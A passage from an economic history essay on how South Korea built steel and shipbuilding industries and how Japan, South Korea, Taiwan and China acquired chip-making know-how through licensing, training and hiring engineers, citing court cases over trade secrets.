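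During the drive, half of all domestic credit was "policy loans", with interest rates about five percentage points below ordinary ones. Firms in key industries could choose a five-year tax holiday, an 8 percent tax credit on machinery or a special depreciation allowance, and they were exempt from about 80 percent of import duties on average. In return, the government wanted these firms to export. It aimed for heavy industry to supply half of the country's exports by 1980, and it passed that share by 1983.

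*From catch-up to frontier* (2024) describes a "carrot-and-stick" system in which the state backed several large firms in the same market, so each competed with rivals that received similar help. The state also controlled the banks and could refuse credit to firms that fell short of its expectations. This pressure was weaker in steel, where a single state enterprise ran the only integrated works.

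### Building the Pohang steelworks

That enterprise, the Pohang Iron and Steel Company (POSCO), at first expected a consortium of American and European firms to design its works and Western governments to lend the money. In a March 1969 report, the World Bank advised delay because POSCO's steel would cost far more than steel on the world market. Lane quotes the bank's view that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The consortium gave up that autumn.

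The lenders had good reason to reject this particular plant. According to *Technological Learning from Japan in the Construction of Pohang Steelworks* (Abe 2025), it would have made only 600,000 tons a year, when single furnaces at modern works produced over a million. It had no coke ovens, so POSCO would have had to import all its coke, and its type of rolling mill gave steel a poor surface. Korean officials replaced it with a plan for 1.03 million tons a year, modelled on Japan's coastal steelworks.

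Japan supplied funding as well as the model. When Japan and South Korea restored relations in 1965, Japan promised $300 million in grants and $200 million in government loans over ten years. According to lecture slides from Korea University, about $120 million of this went into the first stage at Pohang.

POSCO's engineers had started learning from the Japanese before the Western plan collapsed. In February 1968 the Korean government hired three Japanese steelmakers, one of them the successor to the state works at Yawata, to help check the consortium's design. Engineers from these firms went to Pittsburgh with the Koreans and pointed out more than 100 problems in the design. That November, eight POSCO employees began several months at Japanese works, where they sat beside plant managers and attended the daily management meetings.

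The Japanese companies delivered their own design in March 1970. For the important equipment, it included the assumptions and calculation methods as well as the specifications, and POSCO's engineers later used these methods to design expansions themselves. Studying a finished plant would not have taught them this reasoning, which the Japanese could write down because they were willing to share it. The Japanese also talked POSCO out of continuous casting, which Japanese firms were still learning to use and which accounted for only 5.6 percent of Japan's steel in 1970.

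POSCO hired Korean builders and managed the work itself instead of buying a turnkey plant, partly because the rules on the Japanese money prevented the Japanese steelmakers from handling everything. Its engineers accompanied their Japanese counterparts around the site every day. When concrete piles broke or stuck in a layer of gravel, neither the Koreans nor the Japanese on site could solve the problem. A construction chief came from the Muroran works in northern Japan and told them to clear the gravel with a high-pressure water jet.

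Problems with the piles put the hot-rolling mill well behind schedule. The Japanese thought a delay of about three months was unavoidable, but POSCO's president, Park Tae-joon, disagreed. He made managers take turns supervising the site, with a quota of 800 cubic metres of concrete a day, and the builders recovered much of the lost time. The mill opened in October 1972, two years after work on it began. The rest of the first stage opened on 3 July 1973, 33 months after work on the mill began and 39 months after the Japanese delivered the design.

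POSCO sent 152 rolling-mill workers to train in Japan, and by the end they could run the mill at Muroran by themselves. One engineer, Kim Jong-jin, trained in Japan in 1968, helped plan the Pohang mill, supervised the installation of its machinery and then ran it. Abe thinks POSCO learned much more because of this continuity.

POSCO began building the second stage in December 1973 and used its own steel for the piles and frames, so the works was evidently producing usable steel within a few years. It avoided the long shutdown that Yawata had suffered. Abe does not say when the first stage reached its rated output.

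### Korean engineers take over

Completion dates for the later stages come from POSCO, and the other figures from Abe.

| Stage | Steel capacity added (million tons a year) | Completed | Foreign help with construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pohang 1 | 1.03 | July 1973 | 119,007 supervisor-days |
| Pohang 2 | 1.57 | May 1976 | 64,200 supervisor-days |
| Pohang 3 | 2.90 | December 1978 | Little planned, but POSCO had to recall the Japanese |
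| Gwangyang, a second works | Not comparable | Begun in the mid-1980s | Almost none |

The second stage of POSCO's steelworks needed about 65 percent less foreign supervision per ton of new capacity than the first. Although it was 50 percent larger, it took only 30 months to build. POSCO then tried to build the third stage, which was nearly twice the size of the second, with no Japanese help beyond the basic design. Its engineers could not do it without more help. Their experience did not fully carry over to a larger plant, even though it used the same general methods on the same site.

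Earlier research that Abe draws on suggests that latecomers learn the stages of a plant project in reverse, first running a plant, then building one, then designing its equipment and finally designing the whole plant. POSCO followed this order. Its workers learned to run a rolling mill through a training course and some supervised practice at home. It took POSCO about 17 years from the first lessons in 1968 to design and build a complete works with little help.

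Turkey bought steelworks from the late 1950s to the early 1970s and ran them successfully, but it went back to foreign engineers for each expansion. Abe attributes POSCO's better result to its control of the construction and to keeping the same engineers in charge. Two countries are too few to prove this explanation, but it fits evidence from China, where steel plants that had received Soviet training were better at adopting later technology.

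### Hyundai's first tankers

Hyundai, a construction company, had never built a ship when its founder, Chung Ju-yung, decided to build supertankers at Ulsan. Talks with Mitsubishi and with an Israeli–Norwegian partnership failed over who would control the yard. In 1969 a Japanese government team had judged large-scale shipbuilding in South Korea unviable.

Chung therefore bought the know-how from several foreign sources. In September 1971 he hired A&P Appledore, a British consultancy so new that it had no technical office when he first visited, to design the yard and recruit managers. Scott Lithgow, a shipbuilder on the Clyde, supplied drawings and agreed to train 54 managers and foremen. A Danish shipbuilder became the yard's first president and brought four Danish engineers with him. From December 1972, the Japanese firm Kawasaki provided more drawings and training.

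Barclays Bank would lend money for the yard only with a British government guarantee, which officials would give only if a reputable shipowner placed an order. In April 1972, when work on the yard had barely begun, the Greek shipowner George Livanos ordered two tankers of 260,000 deadweight tons, a measure of how much a ship can carry.

To meet the deadline, Hyundai built the dock and the ships at the same time. Workers began making steel sections for the first tanker in March 1973, before the big crane was ready. They lowered a 50-ton piece of the bow into the dock on a trailer, with a bulldozer holding it back. The yard was finished in June 1974, and Livanos took delivery of the first tanker that October, 31 months after the ground-breaking.

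The Koreans at Scott Lithgow bought the largest photocopier they could find and copied everything they were allowed to, including work instructions. But ship drawings leave out details that experienced shipbuilders can fill in, and most of the Koreans were mechanical or electrical engineers. The drawings were also in feet and inches, while Hyundai worked in metric units. When Hyundai tried to join the front and back halves of its first tanker, they did not fit. Scott Lithgow had joined the halves of one of its own tankers perfectly at the first attempt, while they were afloat. Hyundai's workers ran 104 experiments, large and small, before they completed the first two ships.

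These problems caused surprisingly little delay. The first tanker was about three months late, on a schedule that the British advisers had considered unrealistic. Livanos refused the second, which was also late, but his refusal is weak evidence about its quality. Oil prices had jumped, demand for tankers had collapsed, and he would have lost money on the ship.

Hyundai soon overtook its teacher, Scott Lithgow, in output. In an advertisement in Maritime Reporter (1983), Hyundai claimed to have delivered 11 very large tankers by 1976, whereas Scott Lithgow finished its second in January 1976. The comparison favors Hyundai, because Scott Lithgow had a cramped site and little capital. Hyundai's employees also worked sixteen-hour days for low wages, without an effective union, and 34 died in accidents in 1973 alone.

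The yard won no new orders for very large tankers for 12 years after March 1974. It survived on cargo ships, including 24 for a Kuwaiti company, and on repairs, engines and naval work. MarineLink's *Hyundai Building First In Series Of Three 250,000-Dwt VLCCs* describes the yard building large tankers again in the late 1980s. The first of the new ships had a Hyundai-built diesel engine of European design, while the Livanos ships had used Swedish turbines. By the mid-1990s South Korea had a quarter of the world shipbuilding market, about two decades after Hyundai delivered its first ship.

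### What Lane's study found

Pohang and Ulsan were both under way before the drive began, and both became famous because they succeeded. Lane's study avoids this selection problem by comparing all the targeted manufacturing industries with all the others, using official surveys from 1967 to 1986. In simplified form, the main equation is

ln(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + τₜ + Σⱼ βⱼ (Targetedᵢ × Yearⱼ) + εᵢₜ

Here y is an outcome, such as output, for industry i in year t. The α terms remove permanent differences between industries, and the τ terms remove changes that affect every industry in the same year. Each β measures how far the targeted industries had moved ahead of the others since 1972, and ε is the unexplained remainder. As in the study of Chinese steel plants, the comparison is fair only if the two groups would have developed alike without the targeting. Their output had grown at similar rates before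 1973.

After 1973, targeting raised output in the chosen industries by an average of 128 percent relative to the others, or by about 77 percent when industries are grouped into broader categories. Output per worker was 17 percent higher and prices were about 10 percent lower. The chance that a targeted product made up a larger share of Korea's exports than of world exports rose by 10.6 percentage points. The gains lasted after Park was assassinated in 1979 and his successors dismantled the programme.

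Critics argued that the drive wasted money. Yoo suggested in 1990 that it had hurt South Korea's exports compared with those of similar economies, and Pack found that the targeted industries had few links to the rest of manufacturing. Lane replies that investment in other industries did not fall, and that industries that bought from the targeted ones also grew. Some of the export gains appeared only after 1979, so an early evaluation could have missed them.

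Hyundai had too much capacity at Ulsan, where it added a third dock in 1975, when new tanker orders worldwide were over 95 percent below their 1973 level. The yard eventually found other work, but that does not show that the investment was worth its cost. Lane's comparison also cannot show whether the drive helped to cause the economic crisis of 1979–80, because the τ terms would absorb a slump that hit all industries equally. The study measures how much the favoured industries gained relative to the rest, but does not weigh that gain against the cost of cheap loans and lost taxes.

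Lane also tested for learning on the job by checking whether costs fell as a plant's total past output grew. In the targeted industries between 1980 and 1986, a plant's material costs per unit fell by about 5 percent when its own accumulated output doubled, and by less than 1 percent when its whole industry's did. Lane cautions that these are correlations, but they suggest that most of what workers learned stayed in their plant. Either tacit skill or firms keeping secrets from their rivals would produce that pattern.

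## How Japan, South Korea and Taiwan entered chip making

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all reached the frontier of chip making, which the Soviet bloc never did. Japanese firms caught up with American makers of memory chips in 1979, and South Korea's Samsung had caught up with the Japanese by 1991. Taiwan took longer, but eventually made some of the most advanced chips in the world for other companies. All three began with American technology, but they differed in how much of it they licensed, who taught their engineers and who paid.

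### Memory chips and the cost of a low yield

Japanese and Korean firms broke through with DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the chip that holds a computer's working data. It stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell made of a tiny capacitor and a transistor that acts as a switch. A 64-kilobit (64K) chip has about 65,000 of these cells, and a speck of dust or a misaligned mask at any step of production can ruin it.

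A DRAM repeats one small cell thousands of times, so it is easier to design than a processor, and firms compete mainly on manufacturing. Kim (1996), in *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry*, explains that firms raise their yields through long experiments with the details of the process, and that what they learn is hard to transfer to another firm. If tacit knowledge protects leading firms in any industry, it should therefore protect the leading DRAM makers.

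DRAMs from different makers are largely interchangeable, so no firm can charge much more than its rivals. The cost of each chip that a firm can sell is

cost = W / (N × Y)

where W is the cost of processing one wafer, N is the number of chips on it and Y is the yield. Suppose that two firms each spend $300 on a wafer that holds 150 chips (these figures are invented). With a yield of 80 percent, a working chip costs $2.50. With a yield of 40 percent, it costs $5. In mid-1984 a 64K chip sold for about $3, so the first firm would have made money and the second would have lost $2 on every chip. A year later, Kim reports, the price was about 30 cents, and both would have been losing heavily.

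Firms also have little time to improve their yields. According to *Jump to becoming the World's Greatest Semiconductor Superpower*, an account by the Korean state research institute ETRI, memory chip capacity quadruples about every three years, and each generation sells for only five or six years. Prices are highest at the start, so a factory that needs three years to reach a good yield misses most of the profit.

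### Japan's long apprenticeship

Japanese electronics companies started in the 1950s by licensing the transistor. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the American telephone company AT&T, sold a licence to the small firm that became Sony. The Japanese government then limited foreign competition while domestic firms learned. It pressed foreign companies that wanted access to the Japanese market to hand over technology, and for many years it charged a 15 percent tariff on imported chips. It fully opened the market to imported chips only in 1974, under American pressure, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

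By 1976 Japanese firms dominated their home market in all but the most advanced chips. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, explains why they stayed behind in those. When the Japanese had almost caught up with the American 1K memory chip, American firms brought out a 4K chip, and when the Japanese had nearly mastered the 4K chip, the Americans moved on to 16K. Soviet engineers who copied American processors had the same problem.

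The Japanese firms caught up by working on two generations of chips at once. While they were still behind on the 16K chip, they began to develop a 64K chip, which nobody had yet made. They had one in 1979, at nearly the same time as the Americans.

This strategy took shape during the VLSI (very large-scale integration) project of 1976–80, which aimed to pack more transistors onto a chip. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, gives the cost as about 70 billion yen over the first four years, of which the government paid 29 billion. Another page on the museum's website gives the investment as 110 billion yen.

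Researchers disagree about how much the project achieved. American congressional reports and trade journals of the early 1980s stressed its importance. METI, the successor to the ministry that ran the project, links it to a rise in Japan's share of the semiconductor market from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988. Later historians found that only 15 to 20 percent of the budget went to joint laboratories, and that the companies really cooperated only on electron-beam equipment, which draws fine circuit patterns. Shin thinks the project still helped by turning the whole industry towards the next generation of chips and better manufacturing.

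The sceptics have the better case on timing, because Japanese firms were already investing more heavily than American ones before the project began. From 1973 to 1978 the Japanese firms spent 17.8 percent of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 12 percent for the American firms, which cut back after the oil shock of 1973. The Japanese chip divisions belonged to large industrial groups that could support them through a slump. Most American chipmakers sold only chips, so they had to cut spending when sales fell.

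The best evidence of what Japanese firms had learned comes from Hewlett-Packard, an American computer maker that compared 16K chips from three American and three Japanese suppliers in 1980. Chips from the best American firm had six times as many errors as chips from the worst Japanese one. Market share is harder to interpret because it depends on price, and American firms accused the Japanese of selling below cost.

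Japanese firms achieved this quality partly through design, with more conservative circuits and a better ceramic package. They also had long experience mass-producing consumer electronics. In the late 1970s they moved more boldly than the Americans from 3-inch to 5-inch wafers, which have 2.8 times the area but make quality harder to control at first. Intel and most other American producers stopped making DRAMs in the mid-1980s, and Japanese firms came to hold more than 70 percent of the world market for standard DRAMs.

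Japanese firms held licences but relied mostly on their own engineers, and they still made these chips better than the more experienced American firms did. This is strong evidence that a latecomer can learn difficult process skills without instruction from the leader. But Japanese firms took about 25 years from the first transistor licences to reach parity, and by then they were large, experienced electronics companies.

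### Samsung's decision to make memory chips

South Korea had much less to build on. Since the mid-1960s foreign companies had used Korean workers to assemble chips from imported parts, and had exported nearly all of them. *The Korean Semiconductor Industry* (Mushkudiani, 2000) describes state plans for a domestic industry that achieved little. A promotion fund planned for 1969 was not set up until 1979, because steel, ships and chemicals took most of the money. In 1983 wafer processing, the difficult part of chip making, still accounted for only 4.3 percent of Korean semiconductor production.

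In February 1983 Lee Byung-chul, Samsung's founder, decided to invest heavily in memory chips. He chose DRAMs because the market was large, the design was relatively simple, and Japan had just shown that a latecomer could win. The government was unenthusiastic. The Korea Development Institute, a public research body, argued in a confidential report that a chip industry needed a population of over 100 million, an income per person above $10,000 and a home market for more than half its output. In East Asia, only Japan qualified. One senior official privately predicted that this would be Lee's first business failure.

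Samsung had a working 64K chip by November 1983, nine months later. It built the factory in six months instead of the usual two to three years, and cut its lag behind the United States and Japan from ten years to four, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*.

Samsung was slower than the nine months suggest. It had entered the business in 1974 by buying a small Korean chipmaker, so it already had nine years of modest experience. It also started with a finished design, because it licensed the technology for the 64K and 256K chips from Micron, an American firm. It licensed two other types of memory from Sharp of Japan.

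### Engineers hired from American firms

A licence did not come with all the skill needed to use it, so Samsung hired people who had that skill. Since the mid-1960s, many of South Korea's best engineering students had gone to the United States for advanced degrees and stayed to work there. Song (2000), in *Technological Catching-Up of Korea and Taiwan In the Global Semiconductor Industry*, reports that Samsung first recruited Im-Sung Lee, who had worked for General Electric, IBM and Sharp, as an adviser. With his help it found another four experienced Korean engineers in America, who planned how it would acquire technology.

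In 1983 Samsung opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley for engineers who did not want to leave California. It hired Koreans from IBM, Intel, National Semiconductor, Zilog and Intersil, along with American designers from Mostek, a memory specialist. The laboratory worked out how to use the 64K chip design and process that Samsung had licensed within about six months, led the development of the 256K chip, and trained engineers sent from Korea.

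An internal Samsung document from 1989 indicates how much the company depended on such people. Of its 36 development team leaders, 14 had worked abroad, and another 14 had American graduate degrees but no American work experience. The other eight had neither studied nor worked overseas. The Los Angeles Times (1994) profiled one of the returners, Lee Jong Gil, who had a doctorate from Notre Dame and six years in American electronics firms. He ran the research centre that produced the first fully working 256-megabit chip in August 1994.

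Song tested whether these engineers brought knowledge with them. He identified 28 who had filed patents for American organisations and later for Korean or Taiwanese ones. Their later patents cited 572 earlier patents. He matched each cited patent with an uncited one of the same technical class and about the same date. The cited patents belonged to the engineer's former employer more often than the matched patents did, by a margin too large to put down to chance. They also came from the former employer's region more often, but that difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

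The result is consistent with the view that know-how moves with people, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Engineers who kept working on the same problems would naturally cite their own earlier work and that of former colleagues, even if nobody at the new firm learned anything from them. The test also doesn't show how many years the hires saved. Samsung's early dependence on these hires for its chip designs and manufacturing processes is better evidence that they mattered.

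Equipment makers also provided instruction. In 1989 South Korea still imported 97 percent of its chip-making equipment. Samsung was among the first to buy machines for larger wafers, and the suppliers gave it full technical support because they wanted to show that their new equipment worked. Engineers at Zelenograd could not ask for such help with their smuggled machines.

### Losses, and Hyundai's harder start

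Samsung began selling 64K chips in September 1984, just before the price collapsed. By the end of 1986 it had lost about 200 billion won on chips, or roughly $250 million. In 1984 and 1985 it needed to invest three times its chip sales. Samsung was a chaebol, a family-controlled group of companies in many industries, and its consumer electronics and telecommunications businesses covered these costs. A firm that made only chips would probably have failed.

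A trade dispute between the United States and Japan rescued Samsung's chip business. In 1986 the two countries signed an agreement meant to stop Japanese firms from selling chips too cheaply. Japanese firms cut production, demand from American computer makers rose, and 256K chips became scarce and expensive. Samsung's 256K chip had already passed IBM's quality tests, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Kim Kwang-ho to Kim Ki-nam*. Prices began to rise in late 1987, and within about a year Samsung had recovered its entire investment from the previous five years.

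Hyundai entered in the same year as Samsung, with similar funding and its own laboratory in Silicon Valley, but it had never made electronics. It first chose static memory, which is harder to make, to avoid competing with the Japanese. Faulty designs kept its yield unsatisfactory until the end of 1985. It then licensed DRAM designs from Vitelic, a small American company, but its yield on the 256K chip stayed below 30 percent. In 1986 it sold its American laboratory to Siemens.

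Hyundai's turning point was a contract to make 256K chips for Texas Instruments from 1986 to 1991. It learned the process by producing another firm's proven design, and by 1988 it had the best yield of any Korean chipmaker and made its first profit. Samsung had nine more years of experience than Hyundai, so Hyundai's early trouble supports the idea that prior experience speeds learning. But Hyundai also chose its product poorly and bought designs that did not suit mass production, and those mistakes alone could explain much of the two or three years it lost.

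The South Korean state joined in late. From 1986 to 1989 it and the national telephone company paid about $50 million, roughly half the cost of a joint project to develop a 4M chip. ETRI, which managed the project, describes it as a common effort based on technology exchange and competition. But according to Kim's interviews with the companies, Samsung had already started on its own 4M chip, joined for the money and refused to share its work. Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) still learned something, because their staff sat on the committee that evaluated Samsung's progress.

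### Closing the gap, generation by generation

| Memory chip | Samsung's date | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | Developed November 1983 | 4 years |
| 256K | Developed 1984–85 | Not known |
| 1M | Developed 1985, mass-produced from 1987 | About 2 years |
| 4M | Mass-produced from 1989 | 6–12 months |
| 16M | Mass-produced from 1991 | None (first in the world) |
| 64M | Developed 1992 | None (first in the world) |
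| 256M | Developed August 1994 | None (first in the world) |

The lag for the 1M chip is the least reliable figure, because it comes from *FAB / VOL. II*, an online history of the industry. Kim puts the lag for the 4M chip at six months, while ETRI puts it at a year. The firsts for the 64M and 256M chips refer to working samples, and the chips went on sale later.

Samsung was the first to mass-produce the 16M DRAM, although Toshiba had a working sample in 1989, slightly before Samsung did, and Toshiba's was much faster in operation. Latecomers tend to do the opposite, producing a first unit quickly and then struggling with volume. Samsung became the largest maker of DRAMs in 1992.

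Shin attributes the speed partly to how Samsung organised its work. Engineers from every stage, from design to mass production, took part in the whole development process, and Samsung was the only major chipmaker with design and production on one site. It therefore found many production problems before production began. When a yield fell, Samsung narrowed the possible causes to a handful and investigated them all at once, while other companies usually checked them one at a time, starting with the most likely. Samsung's method needed more people and equipment but saved months.

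Samsung also took two large risks that paid off. One was in how it built capacitors, which no longer fit on the flat surface of the chip. Toshiba and NEC, then the largest DRAM makers, put them in trenches dug into the silicon, while Samsung and Hitachi stacked them above the surface. It was not clear in advance which method was better, but yields fell at Toshiba and NEC, and both had to switch to stacking in the middle of development.

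The other risk was moving early from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers. By Samsung's figures, an 8-inch plant normally cost 1.4 times as much per wafer as a 6-inch plant and was 1.8 times as productive, about in line with the larger wafer area. Samsung bought during a recession, when suppliers offered discounts, and paid only 1.2 times as much, so it invested a third less per unit of output than with 6-inch wafers.

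Samsung invested an average of $396 million a year in DRAMs between 1988 and 1991, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the biggest Japanese investor. A Korean official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A New Force in Chip Wars* said each generation of chips cost twice as much to produce as the last, and that one production line for 16M chips cost about $1 billion.

Samsung's methods later spread to a rival, as American methods had spread to Samsung. Hynix, formed from the chip businesses of Hyundai and LG, was in financial trouble when a senior Samsung engineer joined it in 2001 and introduced Samsung's system of mass production. Shin, who interviewed him, considers this crucial to Hynix's recovery in the mid-2000s. Hynix already had skilled staff and modern plants, so it had probably lacked Samsung's way of organising the work, which is hard to see from outside.

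### Taiwan and the RCA agreement

Taiwan's government, like Samsung in Korea, looked abroad for chip technology. In 1973 it founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) to bring in foreign technology and pass it on to industry. Its main adviser on chips was Wenyuan Pan, a Chinese-American engineer at RCA, an American electronics company. According to DIGITIMES, officials approached 14 American chipmakers and chose RCA because it offered the best terms. The licence cost $3.5 million.

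ITRI signed the agreement on 5 March 1976. The IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*, a profile of one of the trainees, records that 19 young engineers left for RCA the next month. The total rose to more than 30. They trained at four RCA sites in every stage of chip making, from mask design to testing and packaging, while ITRI built a pilot plant at home. Shih described his task as absorbing as much of RCA's technology as he could and turning it into standard procedures that would work in Taiwan, which amounts to converting tacit knowledge into codified knowledge.

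The pilot plant opened on 29 October 1977. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that nobody gave the guests protective clothing for the clean room, and staff spent two months removing the dust the guests brought in. Six months after the opening, the plant's yield was 70 percent. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* puts the yield in RCA's own factories at 50 percent.

Shih, the plant's first manager, remembered a slower rise. He told Taiwan Today that the plant reached mass production very quickly and passed RCA's yields "in a few years". His account is more credible than a round figure that later articles repeat. By either account, the plant achieved better yields than RCA using RCA's own process.

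The process was old, however. Business Next reports that RCA's technology drew features 7.5 microns wide, when the best American factories were working at 3 microns. Small dust particles do less harm to large features, so a high yield was easier to reach. The plant's main products were chips for electronic watches. Taiwan was making over a million chips a year by 1978 and became the third-largest exporter of such watches, but it was far behind the best chipmakers.

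In 1980 ITRI created a company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), to sell the chips it had learned to make. It gave UMC the pilot plant, written instructions and some of its key engineers. By 1985 UMC was Taiwan's most profitable company, though it still lacked the most advanced technology.

### TSMC and contract manufacturing

Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, became head of ITRI in the 1980s. In 1987 he founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Taiwan's government put up nearly half the capital, and the Dutch electronics firm Philips took just over a quarter of the shares and supplied technology. The National Academies' *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013) quotes a study that found Chang filled the company with American-trained managers, most of them former colleagues from Texas Instruments.

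TSMC was a "pure-play foundry", a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs and sells none of its own. Customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor, and engineers with an idea for a chip no longer needed to pay for a factory. By April 2000, Taiwan alone had 127 firms that designed chips but owned no factory.

The foundry model also suited a latecomer that was better at manufacturing than at design. A foundry can combine orders from many small customers to reach the volume that raises yields. It can also keep earning from older processes while it develops new ones.

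Returning emigrants supplied much of Taiwan's later skill in chip making. In 1980 the government opened a science park at Hsinchu, near ITRI, with bilingual schools for the children of returning engineers. It also opened an office in Silicon Valley to recruit them. By 1998 more than 3,000 returned engineers worked in the park's private companies, and returnees had founded 109 of its 222 Taiwanese firms.

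The date TSMC reached the frontier depends on whether that means matching the leading manufacturers or passing them. It was roughly level with them by the early 2000s, when it introduced its own process for copper wiring. That was about 25 years after the RCA agreement and 15 years after TSMC's founding. It was clearly ahead by 2018, about 42 years after the agreement and 31 years after its founding, when it began volume production of 7-nanometre chips before Intel had a comparable process in volume.

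### The three routes compared

| | Japan | South Korea (Samsung) | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed technology | Transistor patents in the 1950s | Micron's 64K and 256K chips; other memory from Sharp | RCA's full process, later technology from Philips |
| Teachers | Mostly its own firms' engineers | Koreans from American firms; equipment makers | RCA; later, returning emigrants |
| State money | 29 billion yen for the VLSI project, plus tariffs | Little before 1986, then about $50 million for the 4M project | Licence, training, pilot plant and nearly half of TSMC's capital |
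| Time to first unit | 3 years (64K chip, from the start of the VLSI project) | 9 months (from the 1983 decision) | Under 2 years (from the RCA agreement) |
| Time to parity | 3 years from the VLSI project, or about 25 from the first licences | 8 years from the decision, or 17 from its first chip company | About 25 years from the RCA agreement |

These comparisons depend too heavily on start dates to give a precise ranking, but Samsung was the fastest in most of them. It had the narrowest target, and it could study how Japan had done the same thing and hire people who had spent years in the leading firms. It also spent heavily for years before it made a profit.

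Samsung reached parity only in memory chips. In 1993 memory made up 84.7 percent of South Korea's chip output but only 27.5 percent of world demand, and Korean firms had little presence in the processor market. Shin notes that American firms kept the lead in microprocessors up to 2015, while the lead in memory changed hands twice. Latecomers did best in memory, where manufacturing mattered most, which suggests that shop-floor know-how was not the main barrier in this industry.

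Part of the reason is that a latecomer could buy much of the process knowledge along with the machines. A processor maker had to offer a design that ran its customers' existing programs, which no supplier sold.

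## Chinese chipmakers and the hiring of experienced engineers

China's chipmakers, unlike Samsung in the 1980s, cannot buy the most advanced machines because the United States and its allies block the sale, so they have relied more on hiring experienced engineers. In *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, Tiffert cites a 2019 estimate that more than 3,000 engineers had moved from Taiwan to China for two to three times their old pay. That was nearly a tenth of Taiwan's chip research workforce.

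If know-how moves mainly with people, Chinese chipmakers should have caught up wherever they hired well. If each person carries only part of it, hiring should have helped most with products that one company's staff can largely master, and least with products that depend on hundreds of specialised suppliers.

### SMIC and Liang Mong-song

Richard Chang founded SMIC, China's largest foundry, in Shanghai in 2000. He had spent 20 years at Texas Instruments and then run a foundry in Taiwan, and he brought many engineers with him. TSMC sued in 2003, claiming that SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets. SMIC settled for $175 million in 2005. TSMC sued again the next year and won before a California jury in 2009. SMIC then agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC about 8 percent of its shares, and Chang resigned.

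These hires got SMIC into business quickly but did not bring it level with TSMC. Chipmakers name each generation of their process in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area, though it no longer matches any measurement on the chip. SMIC reached the 28-nanometre generation in 2015, four years after TSMC.

In October 2017 SMIC appointed Liang Mong-song as joint chief executive. Liang had worked at TSMC for nearly two decades before joining Samsung in 2011. TSMC accused him of giving its secrets to Samsung, based partly on a comparison of the two firms' chips in which seven key parts of the process were almost identical. A silicon-germanium layer in Samsung's 28-nanometre transistors had the diamond shape that TSMC used, although Samsung's partner IBM used a U shape. Slicing open a finished chip reveals such a shape but not how to make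 it. TSMC won in 2015, and the judgment stopped Liang from working for Samsung, according to *Leaker of TSMC Secrets Joins SMIC as Co-CEO* (Patterson, 2017).

| Liang's move | Process before | Process after | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Samsung, 2011 | 32 nm, slightly behind TSMC | 14 nm in early 2015, some months before TSMC's 16 nm | Heavy investment; research shared with IBM |
| To SMIC, 2017 | 28 nm in 2015, four years after TSMC | 14 nm in late 2019, four years after TSMC; 7 nm class in 2023, five years after | Large subsidies; a bigger research team; tighter export controls |

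Business Next claims that Liang pushed Samsung past TSMC almost single-handedly. Samsung did lose its lead after he left. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) dates 7-nanometre volume production to 2018 at TSMC and 2019 at Samsung. But two moves by one man are very little evidence, and Samsung was already rich and experienced when he arrived.

SMIC lagged TSMC by four years before Liang came and by four to five years afterwards. (Tiffert dates SMIC's 14-nanometre mass production to 2022, which would make the lag longer, but the company reported its first revenue from the process in late 2019.) Holding the lag steady was still an achievement, since each generation was harder than the last and SMIC could not buy the machines that TSMC was starting to use. SMIC reached the 7-nanometre class only two years after Intel, though with foreign-made equipment.

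In a letter offering his resignation in December 2020, Liang credited the more than 2,000 engineers who had worked under him day and night to get from 28 to 7 nanometres, a job he said would take most companies over ten years. State money paid for much of this. Tiffert cites an OECD calculation that subsidies equalled 40 percent of SMIC's revenue from 2014 to 2018, against about 3 percent for TSMC, Samsung and Intel. In 2020, 17 percent of SMIC's employees left, so some of the know-how it had gained from hiring and training must have gone with them.

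### CXMT and Samsung's 620-step recipe

The memory maker CXMT hired engineers from South Korea. Its alleged methods are unusually well documented because South Korean prosecutors charged ten people in 2025 with leaking memory technology to it. Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) reports that a Seoul court sentenced one of them to seven years in prison in April 2026. Prosecutors said CXMT had paid him about 2.9 billion won (nearly $2 million) over six years. The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak* reports that the next day another court sentenced a former Samsung engineer named Kim to more than six years in a separate case.

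In August 2016, when CXMT was two months old, it first tried to work out an 18-nanometre process from the combined memories of its Korean engineers. Prosecutors say this was not enough, so the company sought Samsung's written recipe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. The recipe lists about 620 manufacturing steps, with the equipment, materials and methods for each. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Blackmail, poaching and theft* reports that a Samsung engineer is accused of copying it by hand onto 12 pages of notes that September. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won, about $1.2 billion, developing the process. A former employee, whose appeal is still pending, testified that CXMT's chief executive threatened to report the Koreans to their own government unless they handed over what they had.

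If the prosecutors are right, CXMT had the experienced people but lacked the document, whereas the usual complaint about tacit knowledge is that documents are not enough without experienced people. Nobody remembers the settings for 620 steps, and an engineer who spent a career on one group of steps may never have known the settings for the others.

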